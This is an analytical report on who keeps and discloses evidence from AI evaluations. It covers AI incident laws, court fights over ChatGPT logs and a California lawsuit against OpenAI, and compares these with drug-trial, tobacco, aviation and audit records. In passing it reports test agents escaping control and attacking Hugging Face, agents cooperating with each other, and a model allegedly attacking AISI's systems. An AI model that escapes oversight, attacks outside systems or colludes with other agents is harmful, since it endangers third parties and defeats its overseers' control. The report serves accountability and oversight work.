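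California may also tighten its own law. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, published on 18 November 2026, recommends wider incident reporting and compulsory independent testing throughout a model's development. Newsom has already signed two related bills. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors.

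The table compares the three laws, with New York's as it will apply from January 2027.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the lab must keep | Detailed description of evaluations and their results; incident files | Unredacted versions of published documents | Unredacted versions of published documents |
| For how long | Ten years after the model goes on the market; five years for incident files | Five years | Five years |
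| Who may demand more | The Commission's AI Office, which can also test the model | Nobody under the law itself; the attorney general has general powers to investigate | The new state office, if it adopts rules for further reports; the attorney general has general powers |
| First incident report | Two to fifteen days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
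| Raw transcripts | At least five random samples per evaluation, and more on request | Not covered | Not covered |
| What the public gets | Summaries of some reports | Redacted documents; combined incident figures from 2027 | Redacted documents; combined incident figures from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |

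### The New York Times and the deleted chats

Courts can order companies to hand over evidence that no AI law mentions. The clearest example so far is a copyright dispute involving ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train their models, and other news publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work.

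OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it. The publishers argued that this destroyed evidence, since people who used ChatGPT to get round a paywall might be especially likely to delete the chat. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted".

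The order only barred OpenAI from deleting logs. OpenAI still held them, and the publishers could not yet read them. The order did not restore chats that OpenAI had already erased, and it did not cover business customers with zero data retention. If an evaluator ran tests under the same arrangement, the lab would likewise have nothing to preserve.

OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users, who had deleted these conversations expecting them to disappear. One user tried to join the case and compared the order to mass surveillance. Wang rejected the comparison because the order only required a private company to keep data for a lawsuit. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June, noting that OpenAI's own terms allowed it to keep data for legal reasons.

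The users still had a good point, because the order covered the deleted chats of hundreds of millions of people, nearly all of whom had nothing to do with the case, and any stored conversation can leak. In October 2025, Wang approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve deleted chats as of 26 September. OpenAI kept the chats it had already saved and continued to preserve those from certain accounts that the publishers had identified.

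### Twenty million conversations

By then the dispute had moved from keeping logs to handing them over. The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations but accepted OpenAI's offer of a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample itself and hand over only conversations that seemed to involve the publishers' work. It said that more than 99.99% of the sample was irrelevant.

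If that figure is right, the sample would still contain up to 2,000 relevant conversations, enough to estimate how often ChatGPT reproduced articles. A sample of 20,000 would contain about two. There was therefore a reason to request such a large sample, although it exposed far more unrelated conversations than relevant ones.

On 7 November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, again mainly on privacy grounds. It argued that a conversation can identify someone without naming them, for example if a patient describes a rare illness and the small town where they are being treated. Wang refused in early December, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

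The judges accepted that users had a real privacy interest but thought several safeguards protected it well enough. The sample was a tiny fraction of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI had stored, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted who could see the files and how they could use them. Stein also distinguished the chats from secretly recorded phone calls, which courts treat with particular care, because users had chosen to send their messages to OpenAI. The conversations that didn't reproduce any articles were relevant too, because OpenAI's defence was fair use, and a court judging that defence would want to know what people ordinarily used ChatGPT for.

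OpenAI argued that the court should have chosen the least intrusive way to get the evidence, but Stein found no such requirement. I think the judges were right about the sample, mainly because OpenAI would otherwise have done the selecting, and a company can search honestly and still miss what the other side would have looked for. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts for the Hugging Face investigators left out most of the relevant activity.

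The privacy objection is weaker for most evaluation transcripts, since the "user" is usually a test script. It would still apply to tests built from real conversations, and OpenAI could object on other grounds, such as trade secrets. But the New York judges handled a sensitive record by limiting who could read it, and courts could do the same with sensitive evaluation transcripts.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

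California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He alleges that they misled the public about safety and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the claims rest on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Both grounds are older and broader than SB 53, so the state need not prove that the attack met SB 53's definition of an incident.

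The state is asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices, require the surrender of any profits from those practices, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of the roughly 700 attacking agents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $3.5 million, a small sum for OpenAI. Counting every customer who read a misleading statement could produce a far larger total. Either way, OpenAI may care more about what the lawsuit forces it to reveal than about the penalties.

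The duty to preserve evidence began well before the suit, because in American courts it generally starts once a party can reasonably foresee litigation. On 3 or 4 August, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's told OpenAI to keep all materials "relating in any way to the July 2026 intrusion", according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The letter was not a court order, but after receiving it OpenAI could hardly claim in court that it had not expected a lawsuit. Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August in its Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), and California served its own on 30 September.

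California courts usually excuse a company that loses electronic records through routine deletion in good faith, unless it already had a duty to preserve them. If OpenAI deleted relevant logs now, a judge could fine it, let the jury assume that the missing logs were unfavourable, or in an extreme case decide the claim against it. The duty does not cover evidence that a container reset or a short deletion schedule had erased before the duty arose.

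Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other. In California, it covers anything relevant that isn't legally privileged, and a party can ask to inspect, copy, test or sample electronic records. Bonta's lawyers can therefore ask for much of what the outside investigators could not get:

- the transcripts from 14 to 19 July, after OpenAI's cut-off date
- the stored copy of the old server, which may still contain the first message board
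- what the on-call staff wrote about the suspicious run in June
- the training records that might explain why the agents cooperated

They can also question those staff under oath. OpenAI could not limit the questions to a list it had agreed in advance, but it could object to particular questions and ask the judge to rule.

The state might even ask the court to let an expert run the research model, which OpenAI says it has deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI would have a strong argument against restarting it. A judge could refuse the request or allow tests on isolated machines. No California court appears to have faced this exact question.

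Privilege is OpenAI's strongest protection, but it protects summaries better than raw evidence. A memo in which OpenAI's lawyers analyse a transcript is probably privileged, but the transcript itself is not, because it would exist even if no lawyer had been involved. This reverses the usual pattern, in which outsiders get the summary but not the raw evidence.

The state can also demand records from others, including server logs from Hugging Face and notes and drafts from METR and Redwood Research. The terms in OpenAI's contract excerpts would let an evaluator comply with such a demand.

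### What is on the record

So far the public has the state's allegations and OpenAI's reply. According to Xinhua, the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed 27. If so, OpenAI had kept more than 50 incidents from the public, and investigators had already used legal demands to obtain a figure it had not disclosed voluntarily.

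The two counts may not measure the same thing. OpenAI might have grouped several escapes into one public incident, left out trivial ones, or found more after it published. Only the underlying records can settle that, and Bonta complains that he doesn't have enough of them. He writes that "the true extent of the company's legal violations" is unknown because of OpenAI's lack of transparency, as quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

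OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a problem every major lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and said it would keep sharing information with the attorney general. OpenAI has published more about this attack than the law required. But the state is also suing over whether OpenAI's public statements were true, and the company can't settle that by making more statements.

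The case is too new for discovery to have produced much. Even if the state had served OpenAI on the day it filed, it would normally have had to wait ten days to demand documents. OpenAI would then have had 30 days to respond, so its first answers would not be due until late December.

### What the court sees and what the public sees

Most of what OpenAI hands over will not become public at that point. The parties exchange discovery material privately, and in a case like this they usually agree on a protective order, which a judge approves. The order might let the state's lawyers and approved experts read a chain of thought but bar them from showing it to journalists or OpenAI's competitors. The attorney general's investigation files are also largely exempt from California's public-records law. So Bonta's office could soon know far more about the attack than METR does and be unable to share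 what it knows with anyone outside the case.

Once a party relies on a document in asking the judge to decide the case, California's court rules presume that the public may read it. To seal it, the judge has to find that an overriding interest outweighs public access, that publication would probably harm that interest, and that no narrower measure would protect it. A trade secret or instructions for breaking into a server might justify sealing, though the judge should seal only the passages that contain them. A company's embarrassment is not enough. The presumption does not apply to papers filed in disputes over discovery, so the public might not see a transcript even if the parties argue in court over whether OpenAI must hand it over.

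OpenAI decided how many lines of the agents' reasoning the investigators could quote. In court, a judge would make that decision after hearing from both sides, and journalists could also ask to be heard.

That only happens if the evidence reaches a ruling or a trial, and most civil cases settle first. Protective orders commonly require each side to return or destroy the other's confidential files when a case ends. If California settled early, its lawyers might have to give up transcripts that nobody else outside OpenAI had read. A settlement can require a company to publish its files, as happened with the tobacco companies, but the state would have to insist on it.

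## How outsiders came to hold drug-trial data and tobacco company files

Nobody outside the labs has a full list of the tests they run, so it is hard to measure how much selective disclosure distorts the evidence about AI models. For medicines, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has such a list. It decides whether a company may sell a drug, and it keeps files on the trials behind each application. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared those files with what doctors could read in journals.

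"Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy" examined 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials (51%) positive, which roughly means that the drug beat a placebo on the measure the company had named in advance. Of the 51 trials published in journals, 48 (94%) appeared positive.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
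|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The journals also made the drugs look more effective. The effect size, which is the average difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores, was 0.41 in the journals, 32% higher than the 0.31 in the FDA's files. If scores on a depression scale have a standard deviation of 8 points, the drug's advantage over placebo is about 3.3 points in the journals and 2.5 in the FDA's files. All 12 drugs still beat placebo, but by less than the journals reported.

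The paper reports an effect size of 0.37 for the published trials alone, based on the FDA's numbers. This suggests that roughly 0.06 of the inflation came from leaving out the unpublished trials and roughly 0.04 from the way journals reported the published ones. In the 11 trials published as positive despite the FDA's verdict, the main result was not statistically significant. Nine of the articles omitted that result, and two gave more prominence to a more favourable one.

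Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had held papers back or the journals had rejected them. They also excluded articles that combined several trials, so they probably counted as unpublished a few trials that had appeared in some form.

The comparison needed a custodian other than the companies. Statistical tests for missing studies are unreliable, and a survey of companies would have depended on their answers. The FDA, by contrast, receives a trial's methods before the results exist. The company later has to report the results by those methods and submit raw data, which the FDA's statisticians analyse for themselves. A company can keep a failed trial out of the journals but can't easily keep it out of the FDA's files. (Chatbot Arena's organisers had a comparable list of Meta's 27 private variants, but they published only the winner's score.)

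Public access to those files was much less complete. For the eight older drugs, Turner's team relied on colleagues who had obtained the FDA's reviews through freedom-of-information requests. Another analysis of FDA files, *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, found that the agency's public release lacked the average improvement for nine trials in which the drug had failed to beat placebo. The researchers found the figures for four of those trials on a website run by the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), which had agreed to post its trial results after a lawsuit in 2004.

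### Four years for the Tamiflu reports

Before the 2009 flu pandemic, the United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of Tamiflu, an antiviral made by the Swiss company Roche. Health authorities expected the drug to prevent complications and keep people out of hospital. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) reports that most claims of these benefits came from a single 2003 analysis of ten trials, all of them Roche's own. The FDA knew about the same trials and had concluded that they did not show fewer complications. It made Roche put this on the label and cited the company for claiming that Tamiflu reduced complications, but it never challenged the US health department for making the same claim.

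Researchers from Cochrane, a nonprofit network that reviews medical evidence, asked Roche for the data in 2009. Roche offered a contract that would have made all the data confidential and barred the reviewers from disclosing that the contract existed. The reviewers refused to sign because they could hardly publish an open review while hiding where its evidence came from. In December, after they raised their concerns in the medical journal *BMJ*, Roche publicly promised to provide "full study reports" for the ten trials within days.

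A clinical study report is a company's detailed account of a trial, written for regulators. It can run to thousands of pages and includes the protocol, the analysis plan and long tables of results. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* describes a German analysis that compared study reports with journal articles. The study reports gave complete information on 90% of the items needed to judge a trial, and the journal articles on 46%.

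Roche sent about 3,200 pages. The reviewers did not realise at first that these were only parts of the reports. When they asked for the rest, Roche refused, and its reasons kept changing. It cited patient confidentiality and intellectual property, and it questioned the reviewers' independence. In January 2011 it told them they already had all the data they needed, although they had not received the trial protocols. In April it added that detailed review was a job for regulators. But the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, did not have the full reports for at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never asked for them.

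The reviewers gained access through the EMA, which had loosened its rules in late 2010 and gave them tens of thousands of pages the following year. The *BMJ* also campaigned for the data. In 2013 Roche finally handed over its full reports, and GSK did the same for Relenza, a similar drug. *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) drew on more than 160,000 pages covering 46 trials.

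The benefits were smaller than governments had assumed. Heneghan, Onakpoya and colleagues report in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for influenza*, a later summary of the same work, that Tamiflu relieved adults' symptoms 16.8 hours sooner. It appeared to reduce pneumonia by one percentage point, but the reduction was not significant in the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form. About 4 more patients in every 100 felt nauseated on the drug, and about 5 more vomited.

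The reviewers' most useful result for the question of custody came from rating the trials for risk of bias twice, first using only the core of each report and then using the full report. Of 62 ratings of "low" risk, 34 changed to "high", and no "high" rating improved. A reader with only the core reports would have had thousands of pages and still trusted the trials too much. A reader of OpenAI's first selection of transcripts from the Hugging Face attack would have been in a similar position.

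Having the full data did not settle the argument about the drug, but both sides were now arguing about the same trials. Pulse's *Gold standard review casts further doubt on benefit of antivirals for flu* reported that Roche called the review's methods unclear and inappropriate. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* objects that the reviewers counted everyone who took the drug, including people who turned out not to have flu. A separate Roche-funded analysis found a benefit of about a day in patients with laboratory-confirmed flu and none in the others. This is a real scientific disagreement. A doctor treating someone before a test result arrives may care more about the result for everyone who took the drug, while a doctor with a positive test may care more about the result for confirmed cases.

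### Study 329

The Tamiflu reviewers worked mostly from study reports. A reanalysis of Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine (sold as Paxil), drew on the more detailed forms that doctors had filled in for each patient.

SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GSK, began the trial in 1994. It assigned 275 depressed adolescents to eight weeks of paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant), or a placebo. In 2001 a journal article by 22 authors concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective" (Doshi, 2015, *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment*). An FDA officer who reviewed the trial in 2002 thought it "should be considered as a failed trial", according to The Hospitalist's *System has failed*.

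*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the data using the company's original protocol. Depression scores had fallen by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. The 1.6-point difference was not statistically significant, and the protocol had set 4 points as the smallest difference that would matter to patients. The company's study report contained the same figures for the main outcomes. The significant results in the 2001 article came from four other measures that were not in any version of the protocol.

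The study report was therefore enough to show that the drug hadn't worked, but not to assess its harms. The company had labelled suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability", a term that could also describe a teenager who cries easily. The reanalysts went back to the doctors' original wording and coded it without knowing which drug the patient had taken.

| Patients with suicidal or self-injuring behaviour | 2001 article | Company's study report | 2015 reanalysis |
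|---|---|---|---|
| Paroxetine (93 patients) | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Imipramine (95 patients) | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Placebo (87 patients) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The reanalysts ran no significance tests on harms, but a simple test shows why the recount matters. If paroxetine made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap with placebo at least as uneven as 5 against 1 about one time in five, but a gap at least as uneven as 11 against 2 only about one time in fifty. Some of the increase comes from including the weeks when patients were coming off the drug, and the reanalysts acknowledge that other reasonable choices would give different counts.

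GSK was fairly cooperative by the standards of the Tamiflu affair. After some negotiation it provided the forms for all 275 patients, about 77,000 pages. But the researchers could see them only through a remote desktop they called "the periscope", one page at a time, and could not print or annotate them. In practice only one person could do the work, and it took her about a thousand hours to read the forms of 93 patients, mostly those who had dropped out. On the 31 paroxetine forms she found 23 adverse events that the company had never copied into its tables. At least 1,000 pages were missing, and one form contained an unexplained notice that pages 114 to 223 were absent.

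At that rate, reading all the forms would have taken about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work. GSK had given access to everything, but in a way that left two-thirds of it unread.

The reanalysts were not neutral either. One had been an expert witness against GSK in lawsuits over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid another to analyse documents for a class action over Study 329. Retraction Watch's *Re-analysis of controversial Paxil study shows drug ineffective and unsafe for teens* (2015) reported that nine of the 22 original authors rejected the reanalysis and called the word "misreported" pejorative and wrong. The reanalysts' best answer to the charge of bias is that they posted their data tables and code, so a critic can recode the cases.

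The article has still not been retracted. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included promoting paroxetine for adolescents and helping to prepare a misleading journal article. The journal added its first warning, an "expression of concern", only in 2025. In March 2026 a judge dismissed a lawsuit seeking to force a retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026), and the journal was still reviewing the article.

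### Registers, a regulator and a gatekeeper at Yale

These cases helped to bring about three kinds of institution, which deal with different parts of the problem.

A trial register is a public list on which companies and universities record trials before they have results, so that a trial cannot disappear unnoticed. The US government opened one, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but many companies ignored it. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would stop publishing unregistered trials, and registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for most drug trials and required companies to post basic results.

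Reporting has improved since then. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the 2008 comparison for four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported 7 of the 15 trials that the FDA did not consider positive (47%), up from 11% for the older drugs. The inflation in effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05. This evidence is thin because it covers only four drugs, and public embarrassment over antidepressants may have improved reporting as much as the law did. Six negative trials were still missing from the journals, five of them for one drug.

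Rules on registering trials and reporting their results are poorly enforced. Turner and colleagues note that more than $5 billion in fines for late or missing results had gone uncollected, and that many journals that officially require registration still publish unregistered trials. A register also holds only a summary, which can show that a trial exists and roughly how it came out, but a reader could not have used it to recode "emotional lability".

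The EMA went further. Since 2010 anyone has been able to request study reports from it, and under Policy 0070, adopted in 2014, it publishes them without waiting for a request once it has decided on a drug. The company proposes redactions and has to justify each one, but the EMA makes the final decision. OpenAI's arrangement with the Hugging Face investigators was close to the reverse. Companies have sued to block the release of reports under the request system, but in 2020 the EU's highest court sided with the agency.

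Policy 0070 has large gaps. It does not cover older drugs such as paroxetine, and a planned second phase covering data on individual patients has never begun. The EMA also stopped publishing new reports in late 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and did not resume until September 2023, except for Covid-19 medicines.

The third institution, the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project, separates keeping the data from deciding who may read it. The project began in 2011, when the device maker Medtronic gave it trial data on a disputed bone-growth product for outside teams to review. In 2014 Johnson & Johnson gave YODA the authority to decide all requests for the company's drug-trial data.

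A researcher who wants data sends YODA a plan that sets out the question, the trials and the method of analysis. The company checks whether it has the data and can share them without identifying patients. YODA's staff at Yale then decide whether the plan has a genuine scientific purpose, and the company cannot use its dislike of the question or the person asking as a reason to overrule them. Researchers sign an agreement and usually work on a secure remote system. YODA has approved most requests, and it publishes them along with its decisions.

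YODA solves the problem the Tamiflu reviewers had, which was that a company was judging its own critics. It does not solve the periscope problem, although remote systems have improved since 2015. Companies help pay for YODA and join voluntarily, so a company with something to hide can stay out. No one can obtain data that a company lost or never recorded.

### The tobacco files

Clinical trial data show what a drug did to patients, but little about what the company's staff knew or intended. The tobacco archive at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) is the richest source on the latter in any industry.

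Outsiders' access to tobacco company files began with a leak in 1994, when somebody sent confidential papers from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a UCSF professor who studied the industry. He deposited them in the university library so that others could use them. *The move to open*, a librarian's account, describes how the company sued to get them back and lost. Lawyers for several US states then used the papers in their cases against the industry.

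Those cases produced far more documents than the leak had. In 1998 Minnesota settled its suit on condition that the companies release millions of pages of internal files, which went into depositories in Minnesota and in Guildford, England, according to *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china*. Later that year, a settlement with 46 other states required the companies to put documents online and keep adding to them until 2010. A federal court later found the companies liable for racketeering and imposed further disclosure duties.

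The depositories were public, but researchers had to travel to them and search through paper using an index. UCSF put the files into a free, searchable library. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* reports that litigation had released more than 47 million pages by about 2008. The library held over 14 million documents by 2022, according to *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing*.

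One study based on the archive shows how internal files and raw data can be used together. In the 1990s the industry cited research in 16 American cities to argue that people breathed little second-hand smoke at work, so the government had no need to ban smoking there. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* used about 500 documents to show that the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds had much more control over the research than the published account disclosed. The original research had also counted workplaces as "smoking" when they confined smokers to certain areas or when nobody had actually smoked, which lowered the average exposure. The paper regrouped the published figures by each workplace's smoking policy and found that a ban would halve the total exposure of people who lived with smokers and nearly eliminate it for most others.

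The figures needed for the regrouping had been available all along. The documents revealed what the industry had wanted the study to find, which gave people a reason to look at the figures again.

Other researchers have compared a company's private and public statements. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* traced how Philip Morris went from publicly denying that nicotine was addictive to affirming it around 2000. The shift followed changes in legal and political pressure, while the company's internal view of the science stayed much the same.

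Even this archive is incomplete. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* found that companies still withhold papers as privileged or confidential, including drafts of presentations they gave to a scientific committee. Some companies had a history of destroying documents. Japan Tobacco was not part of the 46-state settlement, so its files stayed closed.

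| | Who keeps the evidence | Who decides who may read it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial register | The government | Nobody; it is open to all | Anything beyond basic results |
| EMA's published reports | The EMA, as well as the company | The EMA, after the company proposes redactions | Older drugs; data on individual patients |
| YODA | The company | Yale's staff | Companies that have not joined |
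| Tobacco archive | UCSF | Nobody; it is open to all | Privileged papers; destroyed papers; companies outside the settlements |

### What carries over to AI

The FDA gets raw data because a company cannot sell a drug in the United States without its approval. No government has that power over frontier models. The EU's AI Office comes closest, but a lab does not need its permission to launch, and AISI can only ask for data. Roche's behaviour suggests that voluntary promises are unreliable once a product is on the market, though Roche eventually gave in to public pressure without a court order.

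Registration would also be harder for AI evaluations than for drug trials. A drug trial takes years and involves hospitals, ethics committees and patients, so many people know it exists. A lab can run an evaluation in an afternoon and repeat it a hundred times with different settings. Registering every run would be pointless, but a lab could register the tests it plans to use for a release decision.

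Drug regulators have had an international standard for study reports since 1996, as well as shared dictionaries for side effects. AI has the beginnings of a reporting standard in formats such as Inspect's, but there is little agreement on how to classify what a model did. AISI and Anthropic, for example, gave different accounts of whether Mythos 5 had attacked AISI's systems. A standard vocabulary can also hide things, as "emotional lability" did with paroxetine, so it is worth keeping the original transcript along with the label.

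Transcripts are easier to review than patients' forms because an AI model can search them. This let the Hugging Face investigators get through far more material than the Study 329 team did in a thousand hours.

AI evaluation records, however, can be more dangerous to release than trial data. The main risk in releasing trial data is that someone will recognise a patient, and removing names and dates prevents most of that. The Tamiflu reviewers found nothing commercially sensitive in the reports the EMA gave them. But deleting the attack from a transcript of a successful hacking test may also delete the evidence that the model was capable of it. An archive open to everyone, like UCSF's, would suit ordinary benchmark logs and perhaps a company's old emails. YODA's approach is better for dangerous-capability tests, with the lab keeping the files and an outside body deciding who may read them.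 A lab could set that up now without any new law.

The biggest difference between these cases and AI evaluations may be speed. Fourteen years passed between the Study 329 article and its reanalysis, and the Tamiflu reviewers needed more than four years to get and analyse the trial reports. Doctors were still prescribing both drugs when that work was finished. Anthropic released a successor to Mythos 5 within months of AISI's July tests, so a four-year dispute over those transcripts would end long after most people had stopped using the model. The transcripts could still matter to a court, or to anyone asking what the lab knew when it released the model, as the tobacco files did decades after the companies wrote them. But the tobacco files survived on paper in company storerooms, while a lab can delete its transcripts automatically.

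## How crash investigators and financial auditors keep their records

Researchers got the drug-trial reports and tobacco files late because nobody had settled in advance who would take charge of them. By contrast, evidence from a plane crash in the United States goes to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency. The NTSB is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and aircraft makers, because the FAA's own mistakes may have contributed to the crash.

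### What happens to a flight recorder

An airliner carries two crash-resistant recorders. One stores flight data such as altitude, speed and control positions, and on newer aircraft it must record at least 88 measurements. The other records the sound in the cockpit. Federal rules set what both must capture, so the airline doesn't decide whether the evidence exists.

After a crash, the airline has to preserve the wreckage, the recorders and all related records until the NTSB takes custody or releases them. Before then, people may move wreckage only to free the injured or to protect the public or the wreckage. NTSB staff send the recorders to the agency's laboratory in Washington, where engineers download the data.

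The airline and the manufacturer take part through the NTSB's party system. The investigator in charge can invite any organisation whose staff or products were involved, provided it can supply technical experts. The aircraft and engine makers, the airline and the pilots' union usually join, and the FAA takes part by right. Lawyers and insurers may not take part. The experts work in groups, each led by an NTSB investigator, so a Boeing engineer can point out that someone has misread a sensor. The parties may submit their own proposed findings, but NTSB staff write the report and the agency's board votes on the probable cause.

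Parties also agree not to release information about the investigation without permission. In June 2024, Boeing gave journalists unpublished details about a panel that blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 that January. In response, the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to the investigation's information. OpenAI, by contrast, decided what the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could publish.

The arrangement's obvious weakness is that the people who know most about the aircraft work for companies that expect to be sued over it. RAND, a research organisation, reviewed the system for the NTSB at the end of the 1990s and urged the agency to rely more on independent experts. The NTSB still uses parties, in part because it could not afford to employ a specialist in every aircraft system.

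Special rules apply to cockpit audio. A small group of NTSB staff and party experts listens to the recording, promises not to disclose it and writes a transcript. Federal law bars the NTSB from releasing the audio but requires it to publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant, usually along with the other factual reports. Pilots accept constant recording more readily if the audio won't be broadcast after a crash. In a lawsuit, a judge can let the parties hear the recording if the published transcript isn't enough for a fair trial, but they may not pass it on.

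After a crash, the public gets a written version of the cockpit recording and has to trust whoever wrote it. But the airline, the manufacturer and the union, which often want to blame each other, all had representatives present when it was written. When a lab publishes extracts from a chain of thought, usually nobody whose interests differ from the lab's has checked them against the original.

Even this system loses evidence. Cockpit recorders on American airliners have generally kept only the last two hours of sound. After the Alaska Airlines flight landed, nobody switched the recorder off in time, so it recorded over the sound of the blowout. A law passed in 2024 requires 25-hour recorders on new airliners and gives airlines until 2030 to refit older ones.

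Flight recorder data also contains little evidence of what the manufacturer knew. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and the flight data showed that software had repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had messages from 2016 in which its chief technical pilot complained about how that software behaved in a simulator. Boeing gave the messages to the Justice Department in early 2019, but the FAA did not receive them until October. An investigator of AI incidents would similarly need both transcripts and staff messages.

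### Near misses reported to NASA

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which cannot punish a pilot, began receiving the reports instead. The FAA still pays for most of the programme, known as the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

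Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all file reports with NASA. Its analysts read each one and may telephone the reporter with questions. They then send back the part of the form with the reporter's name, stamped with the date, and keep no copy of it. They normally do this within 72 hours unless they need more information. NASA uses the anonymous reports to build a public database and alerts the FAA to urgent hazards.

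The FAA cannot use a report to punish the person who filed it. If it learns of the violation some other way, it can still record it, but it waives any fine or suspension on four conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years
- the person can prove that they reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation or of learning about it

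In NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, the stamped strip is the reporter's proof of having filed a report. Reports of accidents and crimes are not protected, and NASA passes them to the authorities with the names attached.

NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million since 1976. It says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. But after NASA removes the name, nobody can question the reporter again. And because reporting is voluntary, the totals don't show how common a problem is.

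Somebody also has to act on the records. A helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's National Airport in January 2025, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found in existing data 15,214 occasions in just over three years when helicopters and airliners near the airport had passed within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. The FAA had access to data showing the danger but had not moved the helicopter route.

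A similar programme for AI could collect information missing from transcripts, such as an engineer's account of colleagues ignoring an alert. Anonymity would be harder to protect, though. Any of thousands of pilots could have filed a report about a missed approach, but a report about an unreleased model attacking another company might narrow the source to a team of ten at one lab.

### What Enron changed for auditors

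A listed company has to hire an outside accounting firm to check its accounts. The auditors document their work in working papers, which include copies of evidence, calculations, notes and conclusions. The energy company Enron hired Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, as its auditor. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work.

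On 16 October 2001, Enron announced a large quarterly loss, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, began asking questions the next day. A week after the announcement, Andersen's lead partner on the Enron account told his staff to follow the firm's document policy, which was to keep the final working papers and discard drafts and notes. The policy also required them to stop discarding documents if a lawsuit was threatened. Staff shredded paper by the ton and deleted emails until the SEC's subpoena arrived in November.

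A jury convicted Andersen of obstruction in June 2002, and the firm stopped auditing listed companies that summer. In 2005, after the firm had collapsed, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge had not made clear to jurors that they could convict only if Andersen knew it was doing wrong.

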